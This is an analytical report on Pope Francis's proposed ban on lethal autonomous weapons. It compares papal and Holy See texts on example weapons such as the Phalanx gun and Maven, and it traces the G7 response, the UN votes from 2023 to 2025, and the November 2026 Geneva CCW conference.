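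Francis asked governments to ban the use of all lethal autonomous weapons, but the paper would allow some of them under rules. This brings the Holy See close to the "two-tier" approach, which prohibits the most dangerous autonomous weapons and restricts the others, and which the ICRC (2026) describes as widely supported. The concession could make a treaty easier to reach, because navies are unlikely to give up their missile defences.

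The Holy See's clause on accidental casualties is stricter than the proportionality rule. That rule lets commanders accept some civilian deaths for a large enough military advantage, but the clause makes no such exception. It also uses "human" where the law uses "civilian", so the risk of accidentally killing soldiers would count too. If the clause is meant literally, an autonomous weapon would have to meet a much higher standard than an ordinary bomb.

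### Three weapons under the three texts

The differences are easier to see with particular weapons. Each entry below gives the most natural reading of the text.

| | Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Drone that hunts people matching a profile | Software whose proposed targets an officer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Day of Peace message | Human oversight | Human oversight | Human oversight, if the software counts as part of a weapon system |
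| G7 address | A ban on use, but only if the gun counts as a "lethal" autonomous weapon | A ban on use | No ban, but human control over the program's choices |
| 2026 working paper | Rules, unless accidental casualties are likely | A ban, and an immediate halt to development | No ban, but "effective, self-aware and responsible" human control |

The American Phalanx is a well-known ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Its radar detects an approaching missile, and its computer opens fire if it identifies the missile as a threat. The crew have only seconds, so in automatic mode they do not approve each burst, but they decide when to switch the gun on and can stop it. This control probably satisfies the message's demand for oversight. Francis's closing sentence at the G7, about machines choosing to take a human life, does not apply because a missile has nobody on board.

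People can still die, as one did during an exercise in 1989. A Phalanx gun on the USS El Paso shot down a target drone, then fired at it again as it fell, and some of the rounds hit another ship, the USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. A navy might have to expect casualties if it switches on such a gun near a busy air route, though one accident hardly means it should expect them every time. In its working paper, the ICRC (2026) would similarly restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, which clearly include anti-ship missiles.

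The moratorium is harder to reconcile with the gun. If "lethal autonomous weapons" includes every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, navies would have to switch off their missile defences until diplomats agreed a treaty. The Holy See is very unlikely to want that, so it presumably takes "lethal" to exclude a gun aimed only at missiles.

Suppose an officer loads a profile of an armed man into a drone, sends it over a district and lets it attack anyone who matches. Under the World Day of Peace message, an army might claim that a monitor with an abort button provides enough oversight. At the G7, Francis ruled out using the drone.

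In Francis's technical sense, the drone makes a "choice" each time it compares someone with the profile. Under that definition, the officer cannot argue that the drone chose nothing and merely found the armed men in the district who he had decided should die. A landmine arguably chooses in this sense too, since it responds to a fixed criterion, the weight of a footstep.

The 2026 paper avoids the argument over "choose" by prohibiting weapons that "target human beings", but it leaves unclear whether attacking an occupied tank counts as targeting human beings. If the officer changes the profile from armed men to tanks, the drone attacks a machine with several people inside, and their deaths would not be accidental. The ICRC proposes to ban weapons that target humans "directly", which seems not to cover attacks on tanks, and the Holy See's wording may not cover them either. Francis's sentence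 is stricter, because a machine that chooses to destroy a tank with its crew inside is also choosing to take their lives.

The American military's Maven system, made by the software company Palantir, analyses intelligence and proposes targets. In "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026), Newsweek reported that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, but many people presumably worked in parallel, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on each strike.

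One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The cause is disputed. Newsweek reported that press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026) reported Palantir's reply that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

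If an officer approves each attack, Maven is not an autonomous weapon, and the ban Francis requested does not cover it. His word "choose" is most ambiguous in this case. The software chooses which people or buildings to propose as targets, but strictly speaking it does not choose to kill, because the officer can refuse. If the officer approves almost everything within seconds, though, the software's choice in effect determines who dies. Francis saw the same danger in judges who leave the real decision to a program. His general demand at the G7 for human control over the choices of AI programs would cover Maven, but he did not say how much control is enough.

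The Holy See's 2026 paper addresses the problem more directly. It warns that relying too much on automated assessments can weaken a person's own judgement even under formal oversight, according to PCH24.pl, and that speed must not be the overriding criterion for an irreversible decision. An officer's signature would therefore not be enough. However, the Holy See does not ask for a ban on such software, and an inspector would struggle to measure "self-aware" control.

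Whether better control by the officer would have saved the children in Minab depends on what went wrong. If he trusted the software too readily, more time and more skepticism might have helped. If the intelligence was years out of date, he could have studied it carefully for an hour and still approved the strike. Balthasar (2026) argues in *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds* that oversight has to cover a system's entire life, not just the moment of attack. For software like Maven, one person would be responsible for keeping its data current and another for making sure that a warning reaches the officer before he approves the target.

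## How did governments and commentators respond?

The G7 governments thanked Francis but did not take up his request. Their joint statement came out within hours of his speech, so two years of UN votes and the Geneva conference of November 2026 are clearer evidence of how states responded.

### The communiqué and the leaders

In the preamble to their wide-ranging statement of 14 June 2024, the G7 leaders say they are grateful for Francis's presence "and for his contribution", but do not describe the contribution. In a single paragraph on military AI, they recognise "the need for a framework for responsible development and use" and ask that such AI comply with international law. They also encourage more states to endorse two voluntary documents from 2023: a US-launched political declaration on military AI and autonomy, and a "Call to Action" from a conference in The Hague. The paragraph does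 not include a ban or mention the human control that Francis had proposed as a first step.

The leaders were probably not answering the pope, although the paragraph could be read as a refusal because "responsible use" of a weapon is hard to reconcile with a ban on using it. Diplomats usually settle the wording of a summit communiqué in the preceding weeks, and NDTV's *Pope Gives Speech on AI* reports that the news agency AFP saw the sentence about a framework in a draft that Friday. The two voluntary documents were certainly older than the speech, though the draft does not prove that the wording was.

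Another sentence looks more like a response to Francis, but the resemblance is probably a coincidence. The leaders say that AI must not interfere with "the decision-making power of judges", and Francis had warned them that afternoon about judges who leave decisions to software. However, they make the point while welcoming a new group on justice named after Venice, where their justice ministers had met in May.

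The omission of a ban is still some evidence of what the governments wanted. Nine months earlier, the Holy See had asked governments to pause these weapons, and Meloni had announced in April that the pope would attend. Officials had time to add a sentence on human control if their governments had wanted one.

Meloni invited Francis knowing that his star power and moral authority could help the summit, according to the Associated Press report in the Star Tribune, and the noisy room fell silent when he came in. John Kirton, a Canadian political scientist who studies the G7, called him "a very special kind of a celebrity". But no leader at the table, including Meloni and Biden, appears to have said publicly whether they accepted the ban he called for.

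### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions need only a majority to pass and no country can veto them, but they are not binding and none has included a ban.

On 2 December 2024, less than six months after Francis's G7 speech, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. All seven G7 members voted in favour, according to the country-by-country record in the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China, India and Israel abstained, as did Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which presumably did not want to limit weapons they might need against Russia. Human Rights Watch (2024) explained that week that the resolution set up a new UN forum for discussing the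 weapons, so the states in favour were voting for more talks.

A year later the United States, by then under Donald Trump, changed sides. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States joined Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No other G7 member voted against or abstained. The Assembly asked only that CCW states work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

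The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which did little more than arrange informal exchanges in Geneva. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes such resolutions as pioneering efforts to understand the technology's consequences. On that reading, the United States was resisting scrutiny of military AI as well as regulation.

On the same day, France and Britain joined the United States in voting against a resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Francis had asked all three governments for more human control over weapons, but they would not support this resolution. They had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, so they presumably objected to something other than the principle.

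### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Geneva talks mattered more than the votes because a new CCW protocol would legally bind the states that joined it. In September 2026 the government experts finally agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. The proposal left open what the protocol would prohibit, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

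On 22 October about 50 states, reportedly including Italy, France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). That autumn, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

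The conference opened on 16 November. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia delayed it on the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other states carried on informally to get around its veto, according to Politico's coverage, cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

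The majority then made a series of small concessions on wording, which Løvold (2026) traces in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Most states had begun the week supporting a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and "consider and formulate" had been added as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. That night the treaty's supporters offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead.

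At about 2 a.m., the draft asked states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 a.m. the draft contained neither, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seems. The General Assembly used "elaborate" in the mandate for its cybercrime convention, a binding treaty, and Russia itself sponsored that mandate. The more serious losses are "prohibitions and restrictions" and any promise that the instrument will be binding, because without them states could fulfil the new mandate with a list of recommendations.

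Russia and the United States resisted in different ways. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were deliberately filibustering while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, which was enough to block them under the consensus rule.

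The supporters settled because they feared getting nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now negotiate it elsewhere. States did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia never joined either treaty.

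### Where the G7 members stood

By the end of the conference the seven governments Francis had addressed were divided.

| Member | The October 2026 call for a mandate | Reported position at the conference |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed a timetable for binding rules | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| United Kingdom | Did not join | Resisted binding rules |
| Japan | Not named among the supporters | Resisted binding rules |
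| Canada | Not named among the supporters | No separate position reported |
| France | Joined | A "hybrid document", partly binding |
| Germany | Joined | An "international instrument", not a binding protocol |
| Italy | Joined | No separate position reported |

Reports of France's and Germany's positions conflict. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian listed both among the countries that resisted a new law and wanted a nonbinding agreement. The table uses Politico's account, as relayed by Stanciuc. That account is more specific and fits better with the October call, though a government that asks for a strict mandate in October and accepts a partly binding document in November has clearly retreated.

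France came closest to Francis's request. In the autumn it said the conference should give a mandate that "bans completely autonomous weapons systems" and regulates the rest. In earlier papers for Geneva, however, French diplomats used "fully autonomous" for machines that act without any human supervision. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so states would give up little by banning it. The drone in the previous section, which an officer sends to hunt people matching a profile, might well fall outside the ban.

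Britain opposes new rules because it considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. An attack that fails to distinguish civilians from combatants is illegal whatever fires the weapon, and most states have a treaty duty to review new weapons before using them. The United States largely agrees and prefers to leave controls to each state. They are right that existing law already applies to these weapons. But it does not specify how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised, or how much its user must know about what it will hit, and a treaty could. The argument also does not address Francis's objection, because he would forbid a machine to choose to kill even if its attacks fully complied with the law.

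Military need probably weighs more with governments. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that completes the attack by itself doesn't need the link. Ukraine first reported a Russian drone guided by AI in July 2026, after one hit a propane tank at a fuel station, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. A government that gave up such weapons while its enemy kept them could lose soldiers and territory, and Francis proposed no way to check that everyone had complied. Supporters of a treaty, however, conclude from the same events that states must agree on limits before their armies come to depend on the weapons.

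### What commentators argued

Few critics have addressed the weapons passage directly. The best-known arguments against a ban predate both texts, and their proponents have had little reason to revise them in response to one paragraph of a speech.

The American lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in "Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2013) that a ban would not work. They expected armies to automate in small steps, often starting with defensive systems, with no obvious point at which a permitted weapon becomes a forbidden one. They added that a ban might also rule out weapons that would have spared civilians. They preferred to let standards develop gradually through national policy and legal reviews. Francis has an answer to the first point, since he draws his line at the choice to kill a person, however gradually engineers approach it. But diplomats still have to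 define that choice, and the dispute over what "choose" covers suggests that Anderson and Waxman were right that the line is hard to draw.

Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, also doubts that a complete ban could succeed. In *Army of None* (2018), he sees more promise in banning only autonomous weapons that target people, because armies have less to gain from those than from weapons that attack ships, aircraft or tanks. The Holy See's 2026 working paper makes a similar distinction, but bases it on what people are owed. Having both military and moral arguments behind it makes this distinction a more promising basis for a treaty than it would be with only one.

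Campaigners share Francis's aim but seldom argue from his texts. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, comes nearest to his reasoning. She told NPR that letting an algorithm determine life-and-death decisions is not a problem "you can fix with better technology". She also insisted that the commander remains accountable for an attack. That is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's claim that nobody can answer for what an autonomous weapon does. It also gives the ICRC a simpler position, which is that the commander is already responsible under the law and new rules should ensure that he has enough control to deserve that responsibility.

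Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI, shared the worry in Francis's World Day of Peace message about weapons reaching "the wrong hands". She said that some autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy for individuals and criminal groups to buy or even build. A treaty between governments would not bind criminals, but it could make the parts and software harder to get. The ban Francis proposed, which covers only use, would do less because armies could keep making weapons that others might steal or copy.

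Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months and dismissed the American proposal for five years of talks. Her timetable is plausible for states that already agree, but it does not show that Russia would sign.

Catholic writers, including the theologian Elmar Nass, have mostly agreed with Francis. Catholics who criticise recent popes on war are usually defending just war doctrine, as Spieker does against Leo, rather than autonomous weapons. That doctrine could support a Catholic argument for the weapons, since a duty to protect the innocent would seem to favour any robot that killed fewer of them. No prominent Catholic writer appears to have made this argument against Francis.

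### Did Francis influence policy?

Almost all the documents that cite Francis on autonomous weapons come from the Church, including the Holy See's 2024 statement in Geneva and the doctrinal note of January 2025. The G7 leaders thanked him but did not mention his argument.

Many states had taken positions before Francis spoke. In 2019 Guterres called machines that kill without human involvement morally repugnant and said that international law should prohibit them. Florence Parly, then the French defence minister, said that year that France refused to entrust decisions of life and death to a fully autonomous machine. Francis made a very similar statement five years later.

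The G7 was divided over autonomous weapons before the two texts appeared. In March 2023 France, Germany and Italy joined other European states in a paper proposing to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan supported a rival paper that stayed close to existing law. Three and a half years later, the members whose positions are known were on roughly the same sides.

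Support in UN votes also did not surge after Francis spoke. On 1 November 2023, five weeks before the date on his message, 164 states voted in committee for the first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2024), which also reported that more than 100 countries already considered a treaty necessary. Later resolutions received 166, 164 and 163 votes. The texts differed and two of the four votes took place in committee, so small changes in these totals mean little. The only G7 member that changed its vote moved away from Francis's position.

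Some of the summit's guest countries moved towards Francis's position. India voted against the December 2023 resolution and abstained a year later, while the United Arab Emirates went from abstaining to voting in favour. But Mali, Niger and Madagascar, whose leaders were not present for the speech, made similar moves over the same period. Javier Milei, the president of Francis's native Argentina, heard the speech, but his country went from voting in favour in 2024 to abstaining in 2025.

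Catholic countries did not follow the pope as a group. Poland, one of the most Catholic countries in Europe, abstained in 2024 and 2025. Six of the seven states behind the October 2026 proposal have a Catholic majority or a long Catholic tradition. This might reflect his influence, but Austria and Brazil had been asking for a binding treaty since 2018.

Francis may still have helped supporters of a treaty by drawing attention to it, or strengthened the resolve of officials who already agreed with him, but neither effect would show much in a vote. His influence on the Holy See is clearer. He gave its diplomats a sentence they could repeat at every meeting, and Leo took up the cause. By November 2026 The Straits Times listed the pope with the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross among those calling for binding rules. As a party to the CCW, the Holy See could have blocked the weak mandate,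 but like the other supporters of a treaty it let the decision pass.
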